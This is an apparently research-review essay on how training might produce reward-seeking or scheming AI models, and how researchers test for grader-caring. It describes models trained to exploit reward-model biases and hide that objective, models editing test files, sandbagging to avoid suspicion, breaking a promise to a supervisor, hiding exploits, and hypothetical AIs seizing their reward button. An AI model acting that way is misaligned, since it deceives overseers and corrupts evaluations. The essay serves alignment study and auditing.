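Simplicity may favour reward-seekers and schemers over mixtures, because one general motive should take fewer parameters to store than a long list of narrow ones. Schemers might have a further advantage, because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training could settle on whichever is simplest to encode. Carlsmith estimates that this would save very little. If 1% of a trillion parameters stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the network. But a schemer needs concepts such as honesty and reward anyway to do well in training, so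 it saves only on whatever turns a concept into a goal. Fifty bits are enough to pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, so at one parameter per bit the saving is at most 50 parameters in a trillion. He adds that if simplicity mattered so much, we should expect schemers with the simplest possible goal, perhaps to maximise hydrogen, even when training was all about gold coins, and he is sceptical of that prediction.

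The counting argument starts from the same variety of goals. If the reward is for gold coins, a model that isn't a schemer has to want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or reward. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the models that earn a high reward, and the argument's conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith doubts the last step. The conclusion would follow if training picked individual models at random, but training may favour one type of model over another. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't say much about where someone ate without knowing which food they like.

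Even an enormous ratio of schemers to other models might not matter. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every other model and each training step can halve the set of candidates, 100 steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a very large model may get more than a million steps. However, the halvings have to remove schemers in particular, and a step can't do that on a task where schemers and reward-seekers behave identically unless scheming has some disadvantage. Carlsmith ends up with a "hazy counting argument", which he admits is unprincipled. There seem to be many ways to get a schemer, so he gives the possibility real weight until someone finds a good reason to rule it out. One commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's essay considered counting arguments invalid without an account of which networks training tends to find.

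Scheming slows a model down. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its distant goal, and it has to keep checking whether to stop cooperating yet. Carlsmith imagines a network that processes each input in 10,000 consecutive steps and uses ten of them to decide to do well. That is 0.1% of its computation. On a generous estimate, a schemer's simpler goal might save 0.0001% of its parameters, a thousandth as much. Computation and parameters aren't directly comparable, but he would be surprised if the saving outweighed the extra computation. Speed also counts against reward-seekers, since a model with a narrow habit can act without reasoning about reward.

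A network could avoid some of this delay by deciding once and remembering the decision, or by thinking about its distant goal in parallel with the task. Reward-seekers and schemers can also rely on quick habits most of the time. And training may not be precise enough for a 0.1% difference to matter, because accidents such as when the developers stop training could outweigh it. Another commenter asked whether speed belongs in the prior at all, since slowness should matter only if it lowers reward. Mallen replied that it partly does, because a transformer's depth limits how many consecutive steps fit into one pass, whatever the reward.

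Disuse could turn a schemer into a reward-seeker. If the best plan in training is always to get a high reward, the parts of the network that would produce a different plan never affect its behaviour and may weaken. Carlsmith makes a related comparison between two people who stack bricks in the desert for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other for money to spend on paperclips. He would bet that the first is the better stacker, though he puts little weight on this analogy for AIs.

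Disuse alone may not remove circuitry from a model. If a weight has no effect on the choice of action, its gradient is zero, so the reward doesn't change it. It shrinks only if something else acts on it, such as weight decay, which reduces every weight slightly at each step. A decay of 0.01% per step would leave an unused weight at about 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps. Training could also put the weight to another use. A schemer that constantly looks for a chance to escape keeps using its scheming circuitry, which slows it down but makes that circuitry less likely to be lost through disuse.

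Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text, may matter more than any of these today. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning certain hacks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. If a model has a one in a billion chance of trying a hack on each attempt, a million attempts will probably not produce any examples to reinforce. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes how the solution a model learns can similarly depend on which strategies it explores first. An early penalty for a crude hack might likewise keep a model from discovering a subtle one.

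This dependence on pretraining could favour the motives developers intend, particularly if the model has been trained on a description of how it should behave. But the influence of pretraining should shrink as reinforcement learning continues, and unused motives have more time to weaken.

### Held-out tests and changed instructions

Before releasing a model, developers also run tests that play no part in training, and if they dislike the results they change the training or withhold the model. Mallen and Shlegeris describe what they call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An AI that wants reward on the episode will accept, just as it would exploit a bug that the developers were sure to notice. Such an AI is therefore no longer maximally fit once we count these tests as part of selection.

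But an AI that wants to reach deployment will turn the offer down. Imagine a hundred candidate models, of which 60 are reward-seekers, 20 are schemers and 20 have the intended motives. If the test catches 90% of the reward-seekers, 10% of the schemers and none of the others, the remaining models are 6 reward-seekers, 18 schemers and 20 with the intended motives. The schemers' share has risen from 20% to 41%. If developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes, they may also teach it to recognise tests and behave well in them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

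Another option, called inoculation prompting, is to change the training instructions so that they ask for the behaviour that earns reward. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on examples of programs that cheat on their tests, and added a request such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the prompts. They removed the request when they used the model after training. They hypothesised that a model that cheats when asked would not need to learn to cheat unasked. They also expected a request to work better the more reliably it produced the bad behaviour before training, which gives a way to choose one. They tested the method only on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

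If the coding agent were asked to pass all ten tests and sound confident, an agent that follows instructions could also earn 15. It would then tie with the reward-seeker, and the outcome would again depend on the prior.

A different paper of the same name, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), shows that the unwanted trait doesn't disappear. It studied models that become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. When the training prompt called the model a malicious, evil assistant, the trained model behaved well by default. But an instruction such as "You are evil" easily brought the malice back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. The training seems to have changed when the model acts maliciously more than whether it can.

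### Motives that change through reflection

The behavioural selection model leaves out what an AI might conclude by thinking about its own motives. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected such reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Mallen later agreed that it might be the dominant one, and wished he had made this clearer. He compares reflection to human culture, which explains many human desires that natural selection doesn't. He thinks current AIs are too incoherent over long stretches of work for reflection to matter much. But he expects AIs' motives to change during deployment as they gain better memory, ways to communicate with their copies, and control over their own learning.

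Reflection could lead an AI towards or away from wanting reward. It might decide that reward is what all its narrower motives had in common, or it might regard reward as a tool that other people use to change it. Neither possibility shows up in its training record. Judged by fitness, a wish for reward is one candidate among several, and the arguments about priors are too weak to single it out. Designers who wanted an agent to care about P would therefore have to do more than reward it.

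### A button the agent learns to want

Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might behave, argues that designers could create such a wish deliberately. In *Reward button alignment* he considers an agent with a model of the world, a planner, and a learned value function that estimates how good each situation is. The agent carries out plans it expects to lead to good situations. Its designers connect its reward to a physical button on a wall.

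The value function learns by moving its estimate for each situation towards the reward that follows, plus the estimated value of the next situation:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ the next one, r the reward received between them, α the step size and γ the discount factor. Suppose s is the sight of someone pressing the button, which brings a reward of 1 and nothing of value afterwards. If α is 0.5, four presses raise V(s) from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and about 0.94. Now someone promises to press the button if the agent writes a working app. If the agent is 80% confident that writing the app will get the button pressed, the plan is worth about 0.75 (ignoring the delay), while doing nothing is worth 0. So the agent writes the app, although nobody has ever rewarded it for writing one.

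Here reward raises the value of a *situation*, whereas in the maze robot it strengthened the moves that came before the reward. The planner will look for any route to that situation, including routes it has never tried.

Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug. People get addicted by taking a drug rather than by hearing about it, so the agent needs a few real presses. By then it should understand the world fairly well, and it has to see each press, perhaps on a video feed, to connect the press with the reward. Other sources of reward, such as a drive to explore, should be much weaker than the button or switched off. The designers must also keep their promises, or the agent will have no reason to work for the next press.

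He thinks inner alignment is hard in general but calls this case "easy mode", because a button press is conspicuous and comes immediately before the reward. We couldn't point to any such event as "being helpful". He also assumes that security is good enough to keep the agent from seizing the button or manipulating the people who press it.

The agent Byrnes describes wants someone to press the button, which isn't the same as wanting reward, just as a hungry person can want to eat without wanting the signal that eating produces in the brain. So if P is a person who answers by pressing a button, the agent is inner-aligned with P, but if P's output is the number in memory, the agent probably isn't.

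One commenter doubted that the agent would keep wanting the button. Drug addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or want a better one, and a clever agent might likewise treat its craving as foreign and try to remove it. Byrnes answered that people want to quit because they have many other drives, and his plan removes those first. If the agent came to want red buttons in general, it would press a few, get nothing and learn which one matters. This answer requires the agent to keep learning while it works, and to correct a mistaken wish before the wish does lasting harm. Byrnes concedes that irreversible actions, such as changes the agent makes to itself, are hard to predict.

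Another commenter asked whether an agent that reflected on its values would endorse only button presses, since it might also have come to value the things it used to predict the presses, such as useful knowledge or a person walking towards the wall. The learning rule partly supports this worry, because a situation that regularly leads to a valued one becomes valued itself.

A third commenter contrasted the proposal with Turner's rubbish-collecting robot, which wants clean floors and leaves its reward button alone. Byrnes thinks both accounts can be right, since Turner denies that agents will *inevitably* want the button, and Byrnes claims only that designers can make them want it. Designers could also prevent this desire by hiding the button. For example, if they pause the agent after it sends an email, score the email and deliver the reward before the agent resumes, it will connect the reward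 with sending the email.

Byrnes nevertheless calls this a terrible plan. Designers could offer to press the reward button in return for a billion dollars, wait a year to check for wrongdoing before pressing it, and get useful work for a while. But a capable enough agent would do better to seize the button and make sure nobody could take it back. He discusses a more careful version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the AI values a stream of secret codes. The first code provides 99% of all the satisfaction the AI could ever have. If cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing that code, cooperating is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum. If rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing everything, rebelling is worth at most 0.98, even if success would bring the maximum. Cooperating is therefore better for the AI, but only by a very small margin, and only if it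 trusts people to hand over the code.

### A model trained to please reward models

Byrnes supports his proposal, which concerns a future kind of AI, with analogies and a learning rule. Researchers can take a more direct approach with a language model by telling it in writing what graders like. Marks and colleagues did this with a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and repeats it, with some changes, on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

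The training had three stages. First, the model learned to predict invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to film recommendations and to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate, and lower scores to medical answers that advise seeing a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on these biases. Marks and colleagues had it imitate answers they had produced using special instructions, and then used reinforcement learning. The third stage trained it to hide what it was doing. This also fit one of the 52 biases, since reward models, according to the documents, give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

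In the second stage of the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues told the model that its goal was to get the highest reward-model score and collected several answers to each prompt. They counted how many of the biases each answer exploited and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring answers. This is roughly the reverse of inoculation prompting, which keeps the request for bad behaviour in the training prompts so that the model won't misbehave without it. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted the model to show the behaviour without the request.

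Both teams left five of the biases out of the second stage by removing training examples in which they came up, though the model had already been trained on text saying that reward models favour these things. If the model had learned only a set of habits, it should have had none for these five. In the replication, it exploited them more often after the second stage than after the first. The test questions made the conflict with the user's request obvious. Some asked for a recipe where chocolate would plainly be wrong, so a model that added it was putting the supposed score ahead of the user.

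This result depended on the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. When they instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the five untrained biases less than before. They suggest that the filter may have missed some examples. Suppose the chocolate bias was one of the five and a recipe without chocolate got past the filter. A model that imitates the recipe learns to leave chocolate out. With DPO, both answers in the pair lack chocolate, so the model learns nothing about chocolate from comparing them and learns only from the other biases that the better answer exploited.

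A more demanding test introduced a preference that the model had never read about. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which attributed a liking for, say, bullet points either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. They then asked it about an unrelated article. If the model cares about reward models in particular, it should use more bullet points when the liking is attributed to them. For Marks and colleagues' Haiku model, the difference between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. For Llama it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

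The Haiku result is some evidence that training can make a model care about what it believes a grader prefers, rather than only teach it a fixed list of habits. But the effect is modest, and Llama may have learned mainly to act out the documents it had read. Neither result shows whether the model wants high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else. The grader is also partly imaginary, since its preferences come from invented documents, but that doesn't rule out inner alignment.

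Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the Llama model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote, and also when it read the documents about reward models. This suggests that these different habits share a mechanism. But the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the team didn't report switching it off to see whether the habits stopped.

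Marks and colleagues trained their model for an auditing game, in which other people try to discover a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. Asking the model directly was of little use after the third stage of training, but some tricks sometimes got around its concealment. The model revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when Marks and colleagues had it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. Both tricks almost always failed on the Llama version.

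AI auditors have since played the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found the objective in 13% of its attempts. In single runs, the agent tended to fixate on an early guess, and its success rate rose to 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. The most useful tools were those that searched the training data or read the network's internal activity. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

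*AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, gives another reason for caution. Some of the models learned their behaviour from documents and others from example conversations. With its best tool, an AI auditor identified the behaviour in over 80% of its attempts on the document-trained models but only 58% overall. Marks and colleagues' model was also first trained on documents about its objective, so it may have been easier to expose than a model that came to care about its grader in ordinary training.

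## How to test whether a model cares about its grader

Marks and colleagues knew what objective their model was meant to have, because they had trained it to get high scores from reward models. Developers who train a model in the ordinary way have to find out its objective, and its everyday work gives them little evidence. As long as the grader's verdict is right, a model that pursues a good verdict behaves the same as one that pursues the intended task. For example, if a test suite passes exactly the programs that work, both models write working programs that pass.

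To test whether a model cares about its grader, we need a case where the grader rewards something different from what someone else wants. A faulty test suite is one such case, but a model might exploit it out of habit, without any belief about graders. A cleaner experiment keeps the task the same and changes only what the model believes about the grader. A model that pursues the grader's verdict should then change its behaviour, while one with a fixed habit should not. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built an experiment of this kind in July 2026.

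### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The team trains two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to programs that use list comprehensions, which build a list in one line of Python, while users of coding assistants prefer explicit loops, which do the same job over several lines. The other set swaps the two preferences. Both copies then get the same programming problems, which don't mention graders or style. If each copy tends to write in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, its beliefs about the grader are affecting its code.

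Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, about 4,600 for each party's preference. The documents include blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers. They describe what each party rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because the model could imitate such an example. The team chose two other pairs of styles: single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or fails immediately. None of these choices makes a program more correct. Besides the grader and the users, the documents cover OpenAI's leadership, which represents the developer, and a fictional EU regulation, which the team expected to matter least.

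### Why one belief is not enough

In early experiments, each collection of documents described only one party's preference, which made it impossible to tell which party a model was trying to please. When the team tested models they had trained to please a known party, the change in style was about the same whichever party the documents named. The models' reasoning showed that they were inferring their own party's preference from the one described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions for the leadership's sake. The team calls this belief transfer. It need not be a mistake, since a model that wants to serve users could reasonably guess that users like whatever the grader rewards.

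A simplified calculation shows how it helps to give the grader and users opposite preferences. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Let b be the log-odds that a model uses comprehensions out of habit. Believing that the grader wants a style raises the log-odds of that style by g, and believing that users want it raises them by u. If the documents mention only the grader, the model infers that users want the same thing, with some strength t between 0 and 1. The copy told that the grader wants comprehensions then has log-odds of b + g + tu, and the copy told the opposite has b − g − tu, so they differ by 2(g + tu). If the documents say that users want the opposite of what the grader wants, the model doesn't have to infer users' preference. The copies then have log-odds of b + g − u and b − g + u, which differ by 2(g − u).

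Here are the differences for two imaginary models when t = 0.8:

| | Documents about the grader only | Documents that set the grader against users |
|---|---|---|
| **Model that serves the grader** (g = 1.5, u = 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Model that serves users** (g = 0, u = 1.5) | 2.4 | −3.0 |

The two models are hard to tell apart in the middle column but easy in the last. The habit b cancels out in both. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for the contrast. Documents about comprehensions might make comprehensions more salient to the model, regardless of who is supposed to like them.

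The quantity the team reports has the same form. Write R(G_f, D_¬f) for the rate at which a copy uses style f after reading that the grader G prefers f and an opposing party D prefers the alternative, ¬f. The gap is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit means log-odds. A positive gap favours the grader. Log-odds are useful because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 60% is a gap of about 0.4, while a rise from 89% to 99%, also ten points, is a gap of about 2.5. Since the log-odds of 100% are infinite, the team adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. A style that appears in 300 answers out of 300 counts as 301 out of 302, which gives log-odds of 5.7.

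### Models with known loyalties

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to serve a chosen party. They put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in a workspace where a user, a grader and OpenAI's leadership had conflicting wishes, and instructed it to serve one of them. They kept the runs in which it did so and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this party appeared to be its own aim. Then they trained gpt-oss-120b on those runs without the instruction, repeating the process for each party.

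On short Python problems, the gaps always favoured the party each model was trained to please. For example, when the documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences, the model trained to please graders used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if the grader, rather than users, wanted them. But in three other coding environments, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b leans further towards the grader, so training had moved the model in the right direction, but not far enough.

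We should therefore trust a change in the gap more than the sign of any single gap. If the documents about the grader are more believable than the others, every gap will be biased towards the grader, but the bias should be similar for two versions of the same model. The check is also limited because these loyalties came from a fairly small amount of imitation training and may be shallower than a goal that a model learns over a long run of reinforcement learning.

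It is also hard to confirm that a model has absorbed the documents, because its loyalties can distort what it reports about its beliefs. The model trained to please the leadership read that EU law favored comprehensions and the leadership favored loops. When the team asked it which style EU law favored, it answered correctly only 27% of the time. A copy trained on the EU documents alone answered correctly every time, so the model was able to learn the fact. In some of its wrong answers, the model trained to please the leadership recalled both preferences, considered what the leadership would want it to say, and named the leadership's style.

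Redwood Research provided a more independent check with two models that had learned to cheat. Both had practised coding tasks with hackable tests and had discovered that they could edit the test files. The table gives the gap in percentage points for comprehensions on the short Python problems, before and after that training:

| Model | Opponent of the grader | Unmodified | After reward-hacking training |
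|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Users | 29 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Average of all three | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of all three | 2 | 15 |

The invented documents don't mention editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them can't explain why gpt-oss-120b started to follow the grader's preferences about loops. Its training seems to have taught it something more general about pleasing graders. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the difference in the table. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi K2.5 comes from a different company, so it may have had less reason to care about either.

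### Four checkpoints of o3

The main result concerns four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The team trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three pairs of styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. The copies then worked on 14 coding tasks. Ten of these combined a small program with a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the team scored only the style of the code.

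The average gap in the grader's favour across the 14 tasks grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opponent was the user, the leadership or EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. For each of the three opponents, the team calculated a probability of 1.000, given the sample sizes, that the average grader gap had really grown. This probability accounts for chance variation in the answers, but not for the possibility that something other than reward-seeking made the gap grow.

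The growth also varied by task. It was clear on the short Python problems, but on a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and user had grown was only 0.171. The team doesn't know why some tasks show less growth, but suspects that the models recall the documents less often on those tasks, or that those tasks provoke less reward-seeking.

The gap might grow because later checkpoints make more use of what they have read. All four checkpoints answered direct questions about the grader's preference almost perfectly, but the late one mentioned the documents more often while it worked. Among the answers with the longest reasoning on the ten moral-conflict tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned them about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap using only answers whose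 reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. This check provides limited evidence because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tasks, and several tasks dropped out.

When the models did mention the documents, they almost always mentioned the grader and hardly ever the opposing party. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that graders reward single quotation marks and used them, without recalling that OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. So a large gap may mean that the model thought only of the grader, rather than that it compared two wishes and chose the grader's. If Turner is right that a value is an influence that becomes active in some situations, thinking of the grader may be a large part of caring about it.

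### A promise to a supervisor

The team repeated the experiment with honesty because it matters more than the choice of quotation marks. In one collection of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The model then gets a coding task that it can complete only with a certain file-editing tool. To get the access rights it needs, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

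| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the log-odds are ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90 and ln(0.09/0.91) = −2.31, a gap of about 4.2. For the early checkpoint, they are −0.41 and −1.15, a gap of about 0.7. Changing the belief therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training, but only by about 2 early in training.

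In one transcript, the late checkpoint weighed the leadership's view that any broken commitment is a failure against its expectation that an honest answer would fail the grader's unit tests. It made the promise and used the tool anyway.

But the late checkpoint had broken the promise at a similarly high rate before reading any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Documents saying that the grader rewards finishing left this rate nearly unchanged, while those saying that it rewards honesty lowered it to 9%. We would expect this if the model had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. Both collections lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below where it started, perhaps because honesty comes up so often in both.

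The team found a similar pattern in a task that gives the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports. The gap between the two beliefs was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. But the documents in this experiment describe situations much like the tests, where a constraint blocks a task, so the result may not carry over to less similar situations.

### From a gap to a goal

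A large gap is evidence that a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but inner alignment with P also requires the model to want approval for its own sake and give it priority.

The experiments on coding style are weak evidence of priority. Suppose a model gives the grader's approval a weight of only 0.01 among its concerns, and cares even less about the leadership's taste in quotation marks. It will still choose the grader's style every time, because nothing else depends on the choice. The promise is a better test because it involves a competing concern. But even there, the grader's approval only had to outweigh the concerns that came up in the task. Højmark and colleagues note that an authority they did not test, such as OpenAI's published specification for model behavior, might influence the model more than the grader does.

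The gap also can't distinguish terminal from instrumental pursuit, and the team's definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both.

The evidence also has practical limits. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, which are very different from weeks of autonomous research. The evidence of growth comes from one training run without safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that people used. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simple test on which the released o3 scored lower than both checkpoints it was compared with. Safety training in between is a likely reason. The discussion there also mentions that models with earlier safety training reasoned more about the reward process after further capabilities training, though nobody had studied this in depth. So safety training may reduce the tendency without removing its cause.

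### Putting the conflict in the prompt

It would be much easier to tell a model in its prompt that the grader likes one style and the user another. Højmark and colleagues also tried this. Both the early and the late checkpoint leaned towards the grader, but neither consistently leaned further than the other. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the gap between grader and user rose from 56 points to 69 over training, while the gap between grader and leadership went from 50 to 48. When the preferences appeared in the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

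GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, gave even less stable results. Its gaps in the grader's favour were 19 and 40 points when the preferences appeared in the user's message, but fell to −9 and −5 when the team added one line labelling the task "subtle_bug". In one case, the model wrote that the stated preference might be a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. OpenAI reports that metagaming increased over part of o3's capabilities training, in alignment tests, capability tests and games. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* gives figures for something narrower, awareness of being in an evaluation, which rose from 2% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the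 late one.

Metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may work out exactly how someone will grade it and then ignore or even defy the grader. A model can also seek reward without metagaming if it simply believes what its prompt says about the grader. A model that suspects a test may give whatever answer it thinks the testers want, so prompts are a poor way to compare an early checkpoint with a late one.

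The team's choice between the two methods was somewhat circular. They expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and they rejected the prompts partly because the prompts didn't show this growth. Yet the prompts had passed a check in which they correctly identified the loyalties of models instructed to favour one party, while the documents needed a good deal of revision before they gave reliable results. The prompts' instability is a better reason to distrust them, because a result that changes sign when one line is added is a poor measure of any lasting trait.

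### Reasoning, searches and probes

Researchers can also look for models that mention their graders without being asked. In tests designed to provoke this, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and their final action seemed aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on an early version of its Claude Mythos model, which obtained the correct answers to a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

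Such transcripts are hard to turn into a measurement. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. When a model does reason at length about who might be checking, it often considers several possibilities without making clear which one decided its action. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* questions whether some of the published transcripts show metagaming at all. The discussion there includes the researchers' own view that metagaming does no harm in itself and may be hard to classify as terminal or instrumental, and their observation that successful reward hacking remained very rare during the part of training in which metagaming grew.

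A model's actions can reveal more than its words. When the o3 checkpoints could run commands on a computer, they searched for grading scripts or similar files in about a quarter to a third of the tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, and the late checkpoint did so more often. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. But looking for a grading script doesn't prove an intent to cheat, because a conscientious programmer may also open the tests to find out what the program has to do.

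Some evidence comes from a model's internal activity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, its report on tests of the model, describes a monitor that reads this activity. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. The system card for Fable 5 reports that linear probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a piece of information in a network's activity, could distinguish environments that were easy to hack from those that were harder. The difference grew over training.

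A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. Anthropic therefore intervened on Fable 5 while it worked, pushing its activity away from the representation of a grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation does affect what the model does. Højmark and colleagues describe these findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model might use its representation of the grader to work out what a vague task requires, and it would also score worse without that representation.

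### An honest offer of control

None of this evidence shows whether a model wants approval for its own sake. The honest test, which credibly offers the model high reward for misbehaving, could come closer. In a version from Mallen's essay for Redwood Research, the developers give the model full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants only the current reward should do so, even if it realises that the developers then won't release it.

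The model has to believe the offer, and it may suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train the behaviour away. Suppose ordinary work would earn it a reward of 0.8, while taking control would earn 1 if the offer is genuine and 0 if it is a trick. Taking control is then the better choice only if the model is more than 80% sure that the offer is genuine. If it could set its reward to 100, a confidence of just over 0.8% would be enough, unless enormous rewards are worth little more to it than ordinary ones.

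Developers could become more believable by keeping their promises over many tests, or by training the model to trust them. Training it to pass the honest test would be a mistake, since a reward-seeker might learn only that such offers are false. Mallen thinks the test would still work if the model had a weak desire for long-term power, because the immediate reward would outweigh it.

He points out in a footnote that an honest test may be the first time high reward and avoiding removal conflict, since they went together throughout training. A model that has always pursued reward could naturally treat the offer as a loophole and protect itself. A refusal is therefore hard to interpret, because it could come from a well-behaved model, a schemer, a reward-seeker that doubts the offer, or a model whose wish for reward turns into a wish to survive. Acceptance is much more informative, because few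 motives other than wanting reward would lead a model to give up its future for it.

Mallen also suggests withholding a high-quality check from training and using it afterwards to see whether the model has been exploiting weaker graders. This can reveal that something is wrong, but not the model's motive, because a schemer may exploit graders too.

### A user who claims to be a grader

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, November 2026) tested what happens when developers teach a model not to chase its grader's approval and then reward it for breaking its rules. The experiment trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution. Its five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six particular cheeses and favour America. The paper included the last two because the original model had no such preferences, which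 made it easy to see whether the training had worked. Three versions of the constitution gave different reasons for the rules, or none, and the results differed little between them.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded models for answering harmful requests only when the requests were rewritten as mathematical problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, up from 8%, while the models trained on a constitution did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the original model and the constitution-trained models were about equally harmful.

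In another experiment, the models were trained on coding tasks with hackable tests. The original model's hacking rate on one benchmark rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with a rule against gaming evaluations also learned to hack. Adding conversations that rewarded them for following the constitution, including its rule against gaming a measure, did not reduce the hacking. But on written tasks where the prompt included the scoring method, such as a thank-you note scored by counting certain phrases, these models hacked about half as often as the original. Testing them only in conversation would have underestimated how readily they cheat when writing code.

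The study also gives a reason to be careful with models' written explanations. In the experiment with harmful requests, training never scored the models' reasoning. By the end, the models with a constitution argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The same reward had taught both models to answer, so the arguments about rules are unlikely to be the main reason either did.

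In the part of the study that deals with graders directly, the researchers trained the original gpt-oss-20b, without a constitution, and added a paragraph before some of the requests. In this paragraph, the user claims to be John, one of the people who grade the model in training, and says that he gives low scores to cautious or partial answers. The researchers rewarded harmful answers only when the paragraph was present. At the start, the model gave no harmful answers with or without it. After 150 steps, the model answered 96% of new harmful requests with the paragraph and under 1% without it. In its reasoning before the harmful answers, the model gave the grader's wishes as a reason to comply 94% of the time and noted that the conversation might be a test 22% of the time.

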